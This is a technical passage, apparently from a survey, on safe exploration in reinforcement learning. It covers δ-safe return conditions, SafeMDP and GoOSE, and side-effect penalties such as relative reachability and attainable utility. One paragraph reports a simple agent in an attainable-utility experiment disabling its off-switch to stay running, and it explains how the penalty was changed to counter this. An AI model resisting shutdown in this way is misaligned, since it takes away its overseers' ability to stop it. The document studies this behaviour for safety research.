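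The simpler condition can also be too strict, because it counts only models in which return is certain. If a gust of wind wrecks the helicopter on 1% of landings in every model, the score is zero, whereas under the δ-safe condition it is 0.99.

Replacing the belief with a single average model, in which each transition has its expected probability, would make planning much easier, but a policy that is unsafe under the belief can be safe under the average model. Suppose only one action could take the agent home, and this action always works in one model and never works in the other, with the two models equally likely. In the average model the action works half the time, so an agent that keeps trying gets home with probability 1 − 0.5ⁿ after *n* attempts, which is 99.9% after ten and approaches certainty. The true probability is 0.5 however often the agent tries, because an action that fails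 once will fail every time. Moldovan and Abbeel give an example of this kind.

The average model treats attempts as independent when in fact they all succeed or all fail together, so it exaggerates the agent's chance of escaping by trying repeatedly. It can also understate the agent's chance of surviving a repeated danger. For the delivery robot, the crowd is equally likely to be harmless or to pose a 1% risk per trip. The average model assigns a 0.5% risk to every trip, which gives the robot a probability of 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 8%, of surviving 500 trips. Under the original belief, that probability is just over 50%, because there is an even chance that the crowd is harmless.

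The optimistic error is the worrying one for exploration. Moldovan and Abbeel simulated a rover on a map of real Martian terrain, where it could descend steep slopes but climb only gentle ones. Without a safety constraint, the rover soon got stuck in a crater. A constraint based on the average model did just as badly, even with δ set to 0.98.

### A return policy that does not learn

Moldovan and Abbeel write both policies as fixed maps from states to action probabilities. The return policy therefore uses the same action probabilities whenever the agent is in a given state, whatever the agent has learned in the meantime. In a known MDP, this restriction does not lower the agent's best chance of returning. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (Raskin and Sankur, 2014) cites the standard result that a fixed map, without any randomness, can reach a target with the highest possible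 probability. This result does not hold for an agent that is unsure which MDP it is in.

Adding a lookout to the example with two exits shows why. The agent can walk from the exits to the lookout and back. A lamp at the lookout is green if the left exit leads home and red if the right one does. An agent with a memory would look at the lamp, return and choose correctly, so it would always get home. But when the agent returns to the exits, it is in the same state as before, so a fixed map must send it left with the same probability on both visits. The best return probability any fixed map can achieve is therefore still 0.5. If the lamp were visible from the exits, it would be part of the state there, and a fixed map could choose correctly.

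An agent will often have only uncertain evidence about the way home. Raskin and Sankur study an agent that knows two possible environments but not which one it is in. In one of their examples, an action's outcomes have different frequencies in the two environments. The agent repeats the action many times, estimates the frequencies and then chooses the path that suits the more likely environment. For any ε above zero, it can reach its target with probability at least 1 − ε in both environments, though never with certainty. The memory it needs is at most of the order of log(1/ε)/η², where η is the smallest difference between the probabilities in the two environments, so halving η quadruples this bound.

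The agent can even reach certainty when an observation rules out an environment for good. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a 52-card deck with one card missing. The player may look at the top card and reshuffle as often as it likes, and gets one guess at the missing card. A player that waits until it has seen 51 different cards wins with probability 1. This takes about 230 looks on average, and a player that remembers only the last card cannot win with probability 1. The δ-safe condition sets no deadline for the return, so the delay would not matter for an agent on its way home. It could matter under a variant that Moldovan and Abbeel mention, in which the agent has to be home within a set number of steps.

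These papers on multiple environments also differ in requiring a given probability of success in every environment, whereas the δ-safe condition requires it only on average over the belief. In the original example with two exits, an agent that always goes left gets home with probability 1 in one model and 0 in the other, while an agent that tosses a coin gets home with probability 0.5 in both. The δ-safe condition scores both agents at 0.5, but only the coin toss guarantees a chance of getting home in each environment.

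For a single agent, the condition is cautious because it ignores what the agent learns. An agent that uses its observations well can do at least as well as the best fixed map, so its real probability of getting home is at least as high as the one in the formula. Moldovan and Abbeel's agent benefits from this in practice, since it updates its belief and recomputes its return policy after every step. However, the condition also forbids some exploration that would have been safe. At δ = 0.8, it would keep the agent away from the place with two exits and a lookout, although an agent that checked the lamp could always come back. Even with the restriction to fixed maps, deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard.

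## Computing policies that can return

An agent planning under the return condition has to choose a way out and a way back before it knows which environment it is in. Moldovan and Abbeel proved that this problem is NP-hard, so they gave an approximate method that may underestimate the chance of return but never overestimates it. Later methods run faster and give stronger guarantees, mostly by assuming that danger changes gradually from place to place.

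### Why exact planning is intractable

An efficient algorithm for an NP-hard problem would also solve a large family of other problems that researchers believe have no efficient algorithm. To prove that a problem is NP-hard, researchers usually translate a known NP-hard problem into it. Moldovan and Abbeel translate 3SAT, a problem in logic. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three options, such as "A is true", "B is false" and "C is true". A solution assigns true or false to every variable so that at least one option in each clause holds.

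The translation turns the formula into rows of states between a state S and the home state. Each clause gets a row of three states, one for each of its options. To get home from S, the agent must pass through one state in every row. It can leave a state if the corresponding option holds, and otherwise it is stuck there for good. The agent considers every assignment of truth values to the variables equally likely.

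Suppose the agent walks from home to S and waits there until someone recalls it. Its return policy must fix in advance which state to use in each row. If it uses "A is true" in one row and "A is false" in another, the agent gets stuck whether A is true or false. If the choices never contradict each other, the agent gets home under at least one assignment, and that assignment solves the formula. The agent therefore has some chance of returning exactly when the formula has a solution. With *k* variables, each assignment has probability 2⁻ᵏ, so the best chance is either zero or at least 2⁻ᵏ. An algorithm that could determine whether the waiting policy is δ-safe at δ = 2⁻ᵏ could solve any 3SAT problem.

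This argument shows that checking whether a given policy is δ-safe is hard, but the theorem is about deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists. In the obstacle course, one always exists, because the agent can stay at home. To close this gap, the agent can be required to leave home on its first step, with the recall always coming right after that step. The agent is then at S when the recall comes, whatever its policy, so a δ-safe policy exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

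The question is just as hard near δ = 0.9, a more realistic threshold than 2⁻ᵏ. To see this, suppose the belief also gives probability 0.9 to a model in which every move succeeds. The best return probability is then exactly 0.9 if the formula has no solution and slightly higher if it has one.

Moldovan and Abbeel had already stated a similar result in their 2011 workshop paper, for a more general problem that covers all three of their proposed definitions of safety. They also noted that the problem becomes tractable when the agent knows the transition probabilities, since it can then find the best policy by linear programming, a standard and efficient method. The problem is hard because the agent must act well in many possible environments at once. Moldovan and Abbeel compare this to planning in a partially observable MDP, where the agent cannot see the whole state, and in this case the hidden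 part is which model is true.

### An average model with a penalty

A single MDP is easy to solve, so Moldovan and Abbeel replace the belief with its average model after all. To offset the optimism of that model, they subtract a penalty for every action whose effects are uncertain. For action *a* in state *s*, the penalty is

σ(s, a) = Σ E_β[min(0, P(s′) − p(s′))],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. P(s′) is the probability of moving to s′ in one model, and p(s′) is its average over the belief. The minimum keeps only the cases in which P(s′) falls short of its average, so σ is never positive.

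If the agent knows the transition probabilities, σ is zero even when the outcome is random. If a delivery robot knows that its crowd carries a 1% risk per trip, the average model already includes that risk, so no correction is needed. If the robot instead considers the crowd equally likely to be harmless or to carry the 1% risk, the average model has a risk of 0.5% per trip, and σ subtracts another 0.005 each time.

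The penalty is a lower bound on an exact correction that would take too much computation. The average model would give the right answer if the agent added Σ E_β[(P(s′) − p(s′)) V(s′)] at each step, where V(s′) is the probability of getting home from s′ in the model in question. To find V, the agent would have to evaluate its policy in every model. But because V is between 0 and 1, the correction is lowest when V is 1 wherever P is below its average and 0 wherever P is above it. That lowest value is σ, so using σ can only make the estimate too low.

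In the earlier example, the only action that leads home works either always or never, with equal probability, so its average success rate is 0.5. If it never works, the probability of reaching home is 0.5 below average, and if it always works, the probability of staying put is 0.5 below average. Each shortfall occurs with probability 0.5 and contributes −0.25 to σ, so σ = −0.5.

Let *v* be the resulting bound on the return probability. In the average model, each attempt incurs the penalty, gets the agent home half the time and otherwise leaves it where it was, so

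v = −0.5 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5v,

which gives v = 0. The true return probability is 0.5. Without the penalty, the same equation gives v = 1, the optimistic error that the penalty is meant to prevent. With half the penalty, it becomes v = −0.25 + 0.5 + 0.5v, which gives exactly 0.5.

If the action has probability *p* of always working and otherwise never works, the full penalty gives a bound of 2p − 1, while half the penalty gives the correct value, *p*. The full penalty therefore doubles the calculated probability of failure, from 1 − p to 2(1 − p). That is why the agent in the grid world with a return probability of 0.8 moved only at δ = 0.6 or less. Moldovan and Abbeel remark that the correction was twice as large as necessary in their grid worlds. Half is enough here because reaching home is worth the same in both models, so uncertainty about how often the agent gets there needs no correction,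 though the general bound subtracts one anyway. Moldovan and Abbeel kept the full penalty, which is the one their theorem covers.

With this penalty, the agent can plan in two steps. First it looks for a return policy in the average model, where it receives one point for reaching home and incurs a penalty of σ for each uncertain action on the way. This is an ordinary MDP, and its solution gives each state s a value v(s), which is a lower bound on the probability of getting home from s.

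Then the agent looks for an exploring policy that maximizes reward plus the exploration bonus, subject to the constraint

E[Σ γᵗ ((1 − γ) v(Sₜ) + γ σ(Sₜ, Aₜ))] ≥ δ.

The recall comes at step *t* with probability (1 − γ)γᵗ, so the first term averages v(s) over the states the agent might be in when it is recalled. The second term subtracts a penalty for uncertainty on the way out. This is a standard constrained MDP, with a limit on an expected sum. The steps can be separate because the return policy affects the constraint only through v(s), and a higher v(s) always makes the constraint easier to meet.

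The agent solves both problems by linear programming. The best policy for a constrained MDP usually chooses some actions at random, and Moldovan and Abbeel found that following it sometimes led to aimless wandering. Their agent therefore takes whichever of the policy's possible actions has the best safety score. It then observes the result, updates its belief and plans again.

In the published algorithm, the agent also resets its home state to its current position each time it plans, so the guarantee covers each plan separately and not the whole run. Each plan may carry a risk of up to 1 − δ that the agent cannot get back to where it made that plan, and these risks can accumulate. At δ = 0.98, if each of 35 successive plans independently carried the full 2% risk, the agent's chance of being able to undo them all would be 0.98³⁵, or just under one half. Most moves on open ground, however,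 carry no such risk.

### Tests in grid worlds and on Mars

The 2012 experiments compared this method with explorers that had no safety constraint. In the grid worlds, Moldovan and Abbeel modified R-MAX so that the bonus for a move was proportional to the number of unseen squares it would reveal. They ran the explorers in random worlds, using fewer runs for larger grids, from 1,000 runs on 10 × 10 grids down to 20 on 40 × 40 grids. They made some squares inaccessible to vary how much of each world was irreversible. The explorer with the safety constraint uncovered a larger share of the map than those without one.

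The larger test, the Mars simulation, covered an area of 2 km by 1 km, divided into 5,000 20-meter squares. The simulated rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. Its initial belief came from satellite measurements accurate to about a quarter of a meter, and it could measure nearby heights much more precisely. Each run lasted 15,000 steps. Moldovan and Abbeel measured exploration by the reduction in entropy, or how much uncertainty about the height map the rover removed.

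| Constraint | Entropy reduction | Average planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| δ = 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| δ = 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| none | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

Even the strictest of these constraints more than doubled what the rover learned, and the loosest increased it elevenfold. The constraints helped, even though they only removed options, because the unconstrained rover chose its moves as if it could undo any of them. It entered a crater early and spent most of the run stuck there with little left to discover. The constraints ruled out that move, so the rover could use its remaining steps to explore. Among the constrained runs, a lower δ led to more exploration, as expected.

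Moldovan and Abbeel give one figure per setting, for one piece of terrain, so the results do not show that 0.70 is a good setting in general. A rover that accepts more risk could get stuck early somewhere else. The nominal levels also overstate the danger. Where the method doubles the probability of failure, as in the example above, a bound of 0.70 corresponds to a true return probability of 0.85. At δ = 1 the rover could not explore at all, because its belief used normal distributions for the heights and so it could never be completely sure that a slope was climbable.

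The planning times were moderate for a rover that can wait more than 16 minutes for a signal from Earth, but at 5.9 seconds per step, planning for the whole run takes about 24 hours. Planning with the average model and no penalty took only 2.6 seconds per step at δ = 0.98, but it gave the rover no protection.

### Growing a set of trusted states

The method also does not guarantee that the agent will finish exploring. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) provides such a guarantee, with less computation, by changing what the agent is uncertain about. In its algorithm, SafeMDP, the agent knows where every action leads, and outcomes are not random. The agent does not know the safety value of each state, which must stay above a threshold. On Mars, for instance, the rover's model represents the planet as flat, so every move is possible. A slope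 too steep to climb counts as unsafe, not as a failed move.

SafeMDP estimates the safety values with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. After a few measurements, the process gives an estimate and a margin of error for every state, and the margin is typically wider for states far from the measured ones. The agent also uses a known limit *L* on how fast safety can change with distance. For example, if *L* is 0.2 per meter and the agent is confident that a state exceeds the threshold by at least 0.6, it can infer that every state within 3 meters also meets the threshold, including states it has never visited.

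The agent starts with a small set of states that it knows are safe and that are connected by safe paths. It adds a new state only if the state meets the safety threshold by the agent's cautious estimate, and the agent can reach it from the set in one step and return through states that also meet the threshold.

Next, the agent looks for trusted states where a good measurement could show that further states are safe. It picks the one with the widest margin of error, goes there by the shortest safe path, takes a measurement and updates the set. Since the transitions are known, the agent can check for a way back with a simple graph search instead of solving a linear program.

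It follows that, with a probability the designer chooses, the agent never enters a state below the threshold and, after a finite number of measurements, has found every state that any algorithm could certify as safe with measurements of a given accuracy. This is stronger than δ-safety in some respects, because it covers the entire run and holds for each environment that satisfies the assumptions, whereas under a belief a harmless environment can offset a dangerous one.

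The assumptions are strong, however. The safety function must be smooth, in the sense that its norm, a measure of how irregular it is relative to the Gaussian process, is below a bound that the designer knows. A narrow crevasse in flat ground could violate this condition, and the agent might then classify the crevasse as safe because of the good measurements around it. Smoothness takes the place of the prior knowledge needed in "Heaven or Hell". SafeMDP can explore only because the states next to a dangerous state show some sign of the danger.

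The experiments were also less cautious than the theory. In the proof, the margin of error includes a factor that grows with the number of measurements. For 525 measurements and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives a factor of more than 200,000, but the experiments used a constant value of 2. They also used the Gaussian process alone, without *L*, to decide which states were safe. According to the paper, the smaller factor is meant to provide safety in each iteration, not jointly over all of them, and Moldovan and Abbeel made the same choice.

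The experiment used a 120 by 70 meter area of the same Martian terrain, next to a crater and divided into one-meter squares. SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations without an unsafe action. In a variant without the check for a way back, the rover never tried a slope that was too steep, but it soon reached a place from which it had no safe path to its next target. In a variant without the safety threshold, it crossed the edge of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe move, because under its flat model of Mars it could return from anywhere. In a third variant, the rover measured the most uncertain safe states, whether or not they could expand the trusted set. It stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area.

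### Exploring toward a goal

SafeMDP maps everything it can safely reach, which is wasteful if the rover only needs to get to one rock. The same three researchers, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, addressed this in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) with a successor called GoOSE, for "goal-oriented safe exploration". They designed it to be added to any learning algorithm that ignores safety. That algorithm proposes a state to visit, and GoOSE determines whether the agent can go there safely.

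To do so, the agent keeps two sets of states. The pessimistic set contains the states that pass all three tests even if safety values are as low as the measurements allow. The optimistic set contains those that would pass if the values were as high as the measurements allow. If the proposed state is in the pessimistic set, the agent goes there. If it is outside the optimistic set, the agent rejects it and asks for another proposal. If it is only in the optimistic set, the agent takes measurements at trusted states that are informative about the route to the target, until it can decide.

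With GoOSE, Turchetta and colleagues also removed a delay in SafeMDP, which extends its trusted set by only one step per iteration. In a corridor of 100 states where each state's measured safety guarantees that the next state is safe, SafeMDP would need 99 iterations to include the whole corridor, while GoOSE needs one. GoOSE keeps the same safety guarantee and, in the worst case, explores as much as SafeMDP would.

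In 64 simulated scenarios at 16 sites on Mars, GoOSE needed 30% as many measurements as SafeMDP to find a first safe path to its goal, and its exploration cost was 13% of SafeMDP's. SEO, a 2018 method designed to minimize exploration cost, reduced it to under 1% of SafeMDP's. But SEO took about five times as long as SafeMDP to compute each iteration, and it is not guaranteed to find a path when one exists.

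### Developments in 2025 and 2026

Gaussian processes become slow as data accumulate, because the computation grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, replace the Gaussian process with a weighted average of the measurements taken within a fixed radius of each state. A new measurement then changes only the estimates for states within that radius, so the time per update stays constant. The method keeps SafeMDP's tests for reaching a state and returning from it, and it still assumes known, deterministic transitions. Its only assumption about the safety function is a known limit on how fast the function changes.

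In exchange for this speed, the agent has to be more cautious and needs more measurements to expand its trusted set, because an average over nearby states can be wrong by up to the radius times *L*, however many measurements the agent takes. On a Martian grid of 40 × 40 squares, the exploration phase took 0.8 seconds, compared with 10.7 seconds for a method based on Gaussian processes. The Gaussian process method entered one unsafe state and the new method entered none. Murali and colleagues also report that their method certified 1,979 safe states, compared with 674 for the older method. But the larger figure cannot be a count of different safe squares, because the grid has only 1,600 squares and about a sixth of them are unsafe.

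*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that the agent knows where its actions lead. It covers systems such as a drone that has to learn its own aerodynamics in one uninterrupted flight. The drone keeps a set of plausible models of its dynamics. Each plan must avoid all obstacles and end in a known safe set under every model in the set of plausible models. Under at least one of them, the plan must also pass through a state where the drone would learn something.

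Such a plan is informative whether or not the drone follows the predicted path. If it does, it reaches the state where it planned to take a measurement, and if it strays, it can use the deviation to correct its model. Prajapat and colleagues prove that the system stays safe with high probability and learns its dynamics to within a chosen tolerance in finite time, as far as noise allows. When the system is also trying to earn reward, it must remain able to return to the safe set but need not do so.

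As in Moldovan and Abbeel's condition, a single policy has to work for all the models, but it must succeed in every plausible model, not just on average, and within a fixed number of steps. The method assumes bounded noise and a known bound on how irregular the dynamics are, much as SafeMDP does for the safety function. It cannot find safe behavior that the agent could discover only by first acting unsafely.

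*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) also handles unknown dynamics under similar smoothness assumptions, but it does not require the agent to return. The agent learns over many episodes, and its expected discounted cost must stay within a budget in each one. A policy that ends in a trap can meet that requirement if being trapped incurs little cost or happens late enough.

*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) keeps the return requirement and extends GoOSE to environments where actions have random outcomes with known probabilities. When the set of states is finite, the agent must be able to return with probability 1 without ever leaving the states it predicts to be safe. The algorithm keeps a state only if some action there has a chance of bringing the agent closer to the trusted set and no chance of taking it outside the predicted safe states. Discarding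 the other states can make some of the remaining ones risky, so the algorithm repeats the search until nothing changes.

Suppose a rover on an icy slope has a 10% chance of getting up on each attempt and otherwise slides back to where it started. The rover passes the test because it can keep trying until it succeeds. If each attempt also carried a one-in-a-million chance of sliding into a pit, the rover would fail the test. Moldovan and Abbeel rejected δ = 1 because of such small risks. Shinde and colleagues can use the requirement only where the possible outcomes of an action are limited enough for the agent to rule out every bad one.

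In continuous spaces, Shinde and colleagues drop the return requirement because keeping track of the sets would take too much computation. The agent still avoids unsafe states but may get stuck. They also lose the guarantee of return in a task where a robot arm has to move among several bottles without tipping any over. The algorithm works out a safe set for each bottle and lets the arm move only where all these sets overlap. But the arm pushes the bottles, and each time a bottle moves, the overlap can lose positions the arm needs to return.

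## Cases where the ergodicity-based definition gives the wrong answer

Even with a single learner, the return condition allows some harmful policies and forbids some harmless ones, and a better algorithm for enforcing the condition would not fix this. Researchers have published several of these cases, and the rest follow from Moldovan and Abbeel's formula with a little arithmetic.

### Harm with a way home

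Moldovan and Abbeel point out that every policy is δ-safe in an ergodic environment. The condition therefore cannot exclude any harm that can be undone. For example, a policy that fully drains the can-collecting robot's battery every hour counts as safe even at δ = 1, as long as somebody rescues the robot.

The same holds when people get hurt. Suppose a hospital robot serves soup and sometimes scalds a patient. The burn heals within weeks, and the robot can always drive back to the kitchen. If every state is reachable from every other, a policy that scalds a patient every day gets the same score as a careful one, because the formula depends only on where the robot is when it is recalled and whether it can get home from there, not on what it did before then.

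### Permanent changes that do no harm

The opposite error occurs when an agent has to use something up. Suppose a rover's state includes its fuel level, its home state is "at the base with a full tank", and nobody can refill the tank. Once the rover has burned any fuel, it can never return to that state. If it leaves on the first step and γ = 0.99, it will be in its home state when recalled only if the recall comes immediately, which has probability 0.01. Almost any useful trip therefore counts as unsafe at any reasonable δ.

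The fuel example follows from the formula. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) make the same objection using an omelette in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. An agent that must never make its starting state unreachable cannot break an egg, however high the reward for cooking. They also object that such a criterion ignores how much damage the agent does. Once the agent has broken one vase, it can no longer return to its starting state, so breaking another ninety-nine makes no difference under the criterion.

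They tested this in a small grid world where a box blocks the agent's way. On the short route, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box aside and could later push it back, but it would then be standing on the other side of the box. Both routes therefore make the exact starting state unreachable. An agent penalized for this received the full penalty on either route, so it learned to take the short one.

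A designer can avoid some of these errors by replacing the home state with a set of states, such as "at the base with any amount of fuel". The formula works just as well with a set. But the designer then has to list which changes matter, and will want to ignore the eggs but not the vases. The return condition was appealing partly because it seemed to make such a list unnecessary.

### What the state includes

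Whether an agent can return to a state also depends on how the designer describes the environment. If the state includes a clock, no state occurs twice. A robot at its base at noon cannot return to that state a minute later, even if it has not moved, so every policy fails the safety test. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) makes a similar point about penalties for differences from the starting state, which can penalize an agent because a clock's hands have moved.

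If the state omits the damage, everything is reversible. The Markov property requires the state to include only what affects future states and rewards. Suppose the delivery robot scratches parked cars, and the scratches change neither its movements nor its reward. A model that records only the robot's position is then a correct MDP, in which the robot can always get home after scratching every car on the street. If the designer adds the scratches to the state, the same behavior is irreversible. (The same choice arises over what other agents remember.)

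In the coin game, whether the agent can return home depends on how "home" is defined. Baumann and colleagues mention that a designer can add the agent's wealth to the state, so that each reward depends only on the current state and the toss. A win multiplies wealth by 3/2 and a loss multiplies it by 3/5. No combination of these factors equals 1, so the agent will never again have exactly the 100 it started with. If home instead means "at least 100", two wins in a row are enough to make up for a loss.

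### A trap beyond the recall time

The return condition averages over recall times, so a policy that is certain to enter a trap at step 200 passes at δ = 0.8 when γ = 0.99. Moldovan and Abbeel used γ = 0.999 for their Mars simulation, where a recall comes after about 1,000 steps on average. With that value, a policy that is certain to enter a trap at step 4,000 passes even at δ = 0.98, although the simulated runs lasted 15,000 steps. A fixed recall time can be worse, because if the recall always comes at step 199, the policy that enters the trap at step 200 counts as safe at δ = 1.

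These numbers follow from the formula, but Moldovan and Abbeel's agent replans after every step. When the trap is *n* steps away, the old plan has a return probability of 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is below 0.8 once *n* is 160 or less. The agent would therefore abandon the plan around step 40, when it can still return. Replanning helps only if the agent's belief predicts the trap before it is too late. It does not help an agent that has to follow one policy to the end, such as a probe that is out of contact and cannot replan on board.

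### A home that moves with the agent

In the published algorithm, however, replanning also moves the home state, so the risks of successive plans can add up. In the worst case, the agent's chance of returning to its first home state after *n* steps falls towards δⁿ. With δ = 0.98, that is just under one half after 35 steps.

This worst case needs strong assumptions. The agent carries out only the first action of each plan, so that action would have to account for nearly all the risk allowed for the whole plan. The risks would also have to be independent. If a single unknown fact, such as whether the soil is loose, determined whether every step could be undone, the chance of undoing them all would stay near 98%. There would have to be no detour, since a rover that cannot retrace its last step might still get home another way. The agent's estimate of the risk would also have to be exact. Where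 the algorithm overestimates the risk by a factor of two, as in Moldovan and Abbeel's grid worlds, a nominal 2% is really 1%, and the chance of undoing all 35 steps is about 70%.

The alternatives also have drawbacks. A joint guarantee makes the agent very cautious, because every step beyond the known safe area uses up part of a fixed total allowed risk. A total of 2% spread evenly over 15,000 steps allows a risk of about 1.3 in a million per step. If the agent instead kept its first home throughout, it might reach a state where its probability of returning is 0.97, and then have no plan that satisfies δ = 0.98, not even going straight home.

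### Adding other constraints

The simplest repair is to add other conditions to the return condition. Moldovan and Abbeel let a designer combine the main constraint with optional ones, such as a deadline for the return or a list of safe states, and give each its own δ. A designer could require the hospital robot to remain able to return and to keep its risk of scalding anybody below 1%. SafeMDP likewise requires both a safety threshold and a way back.

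In *Online Markov Decision Processes with Terminal Law Constraints*, Marin Moreno and Brégère (2026) study a group of identical agents whose policy should keep the total loss low and return them to their initial *distribution* of states after a fixed number of steps. A fleet of rental scooters would meet the second requirement if each station had as many scooters every morning as on the first day, no matter which ones. They measure a learner by a combination of its excess loss and its failure to restore the distribution, and prove that this total grows more slowly than time. Agents that restore the distribution in every period can keep learning without anybody resetting them.

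But extra constraints can only remove policies from the permitted set. They can exclude the scalding robot if the designer thought of scalding, but to permit the omelette or the trip that uses fuel, the designer has to weaken the requirement to return.

### Comparing the agent's effects with a baseline

Krakovna and colleagues replace the strict requirement with a penalty, so that a large enough benefit can justify an irreversible change. On each step the agent receives

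r − β d(s; s′),

where r is the ordinary reward, s is the state that the agent has brought about, s′ is a baseline state for comparison, and *d* measures how far s falls short of s′. With a suitable β, the reward for the omelette outweighs the broken eggs, while the few seconds saved by walking through a vase do not outweigh the vase.

Their measure *d*, called relative reachability, is the average loss of access to all states:

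d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

The sum runs over all states x, |S| is the number of states, and R(s; x) is the highest probability of ever reaching x from s. (A discounted version also penalizes the agent for making states slower to reach.) Suppose the only thing that can change is which of three vases are intact. This gives eight states, and an agent that has broken nothing can still reach all of them. Breaking one vase makes four states unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5, and breaking all three makes seven unreachable, for a penalty of 0.875.

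The measure is therefore sensitive to the amount of damage, unlike the probability of return, which is zero in both cases, but this sensitivity is limited. With a hundred vases, the penalty is still 0.5 for breaking the first and just under 1 for breaking all of them, because each broken vase halves the number of combinations that remain. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value, which would again require information from the designer.

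The choice of baseline matters as much as the measure. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has an incentive to prevent changes it did not cause. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, who eats it at the end. Agents using relative reachability with this baseline took the sushi off the belt, because eating it is irreversible. If the baseline is instead the state that would have resulted had the agent never acted, letting the person eat the sushi incurs no penalty, because the person eats it in the baseline too. A clock in the state also adds no penalty, since past times are unreachable whether or not the agent acts. Burning fuel does incur a small penalty, which is 0.01 for one unit if the tank has 100 levels and nothing else changes.

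That inaction baseline causes a different problem when the agent's task is to prevent something. In another test, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken had the agent done nothing, so the outcome differs from the baseline for as long as the vase stays intact. Some agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Turner and colleagues introduced a stepwise baseline, which removes this incentive by comparing each action only with doing nothing on that step. To catch delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks two steps after the agent puts it on the belt, the agent also has to predict what would follow from acting and from doing nothing.

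"Doing nothing" is not always a sensible comparison. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road. If the agent did nothing, the car would crash, so it incurs no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats.

Turner and colleagues generalize reachability to *attainable utility*, the value an agent could obtain if it pursued some other goal. They choose a set of auxiliary reward functions Rᵢ. For each action *a* in state *s*, the penalty is

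Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where Qᵢ is the best discounted total of Rᵢ that the agent could still achieve after the action, and ∅ means doing nothing. They divide the penalty by the total of Qᵢ(s, ∅), multiply it by a weight λ and subtract it from the reward. The auxiliary rewards can be random. In one of their grid worlds, five random functions were enough to keep the agent from pushing a crate into a corner, presumably because a stuck crate makes many different goals harder to achieve.

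The penalty covers increases as well as decreases, because an agent that avoids being switched off becomes better able to achieve nearly every goal. If only decreases counted, it could disable its off-switch without penalty. Even so, an agent that looked only one step ahead did disable the switch. Suppose the one auxiliary goal is to stay on, and the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch. Doing nothing on the first step barely reduces how well the agent can achieve that goal, because it could still disable the switch on the second. At γ = 0.996, the penalty for disabling the switch on the first step is then 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 250. Turner and colleagues address this by simulating several further steps of inaction before comparing the values.

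A penalty alone does not guarantee any particular level of safety, and the designer has to choose its weight, λ. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends attainable utility preservation with a method that adjusts λ while the agent operates and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This guarantee suits harms that can recur, but it is less useful against a disaster that ends the run, because even one such disaster is unacceptable.

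These measures also do not ensure safe exploration. In the experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, each agent trained for 10,000 episodes and could break things in any of them, because the world was reset after each one. Turner and colleagues write that they are concerned with the agent's final policy, not its mistakes during training. Their measure helps define which changes an agent should avoid, but an agent that encounters a vase for the first time still has to know that the vase can break.

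### An agent that tries everything

A theorem by Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, limits how far we can expect a sufficiently capable learner to work out the dangers for itself. The theorem concerns agents that are *asymptotically optimal*, meaning that in every environment a computer could simulate, the agent eventually does as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. This is a modest goal, since even an agent in a trap achieves it.

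The theorem assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the true environment has no "heaven", where an agent can get close to the maximum reward forever. Under these assumptions, for any event, an asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause it or lose access to it. Losing access means, roughly, that from some time on the agent never again has a recognizable opportunity to cause the event with more than negligible probability. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. It is harmless for a chess program, which can play without being able to destroy itself, but an autopilot that cannot crash the plane has presumably lost control of it.

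The proof shows that an asymptotically optimal agent must try every course of action infinitely often, as long as the opportunity keeps arising. Suppose the agent has tried some course of action 1,000 times, with poor results, and never tries it again. There is another computable environment that looks exactly the same up to this point, but where the 1,001st attempt leads to maximum reward forever. In that environment, the agent would never get this reward, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. But if a course of action destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time, the agent survives *n* attempts with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as *n* grows.

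Cohen and colleagues also prove a slightly weaker result for agents that are optimal only on average over time. Since the theorem covers any event, we can apply it to the event that the agent can no longer return home. If an asymptotically optimal agent keeps having the chance to pass a point of no return, it will eventually do so, and therefore it cannot remain δ-safe indefinitely.

The theorem does not apply to an agent that is willing to leave some possibilities untested. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that this time will never come. With a discount rate of 0.9, trying the second action on the first step raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. But if the agent first tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the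 probability that it will ever give a reward is only 1 in 103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, which is less than 0.5, so an agent that maximizes expected reward never tries again. It may miss the higher reward forever, but Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable when exploration is dangerous.

### Asking for help

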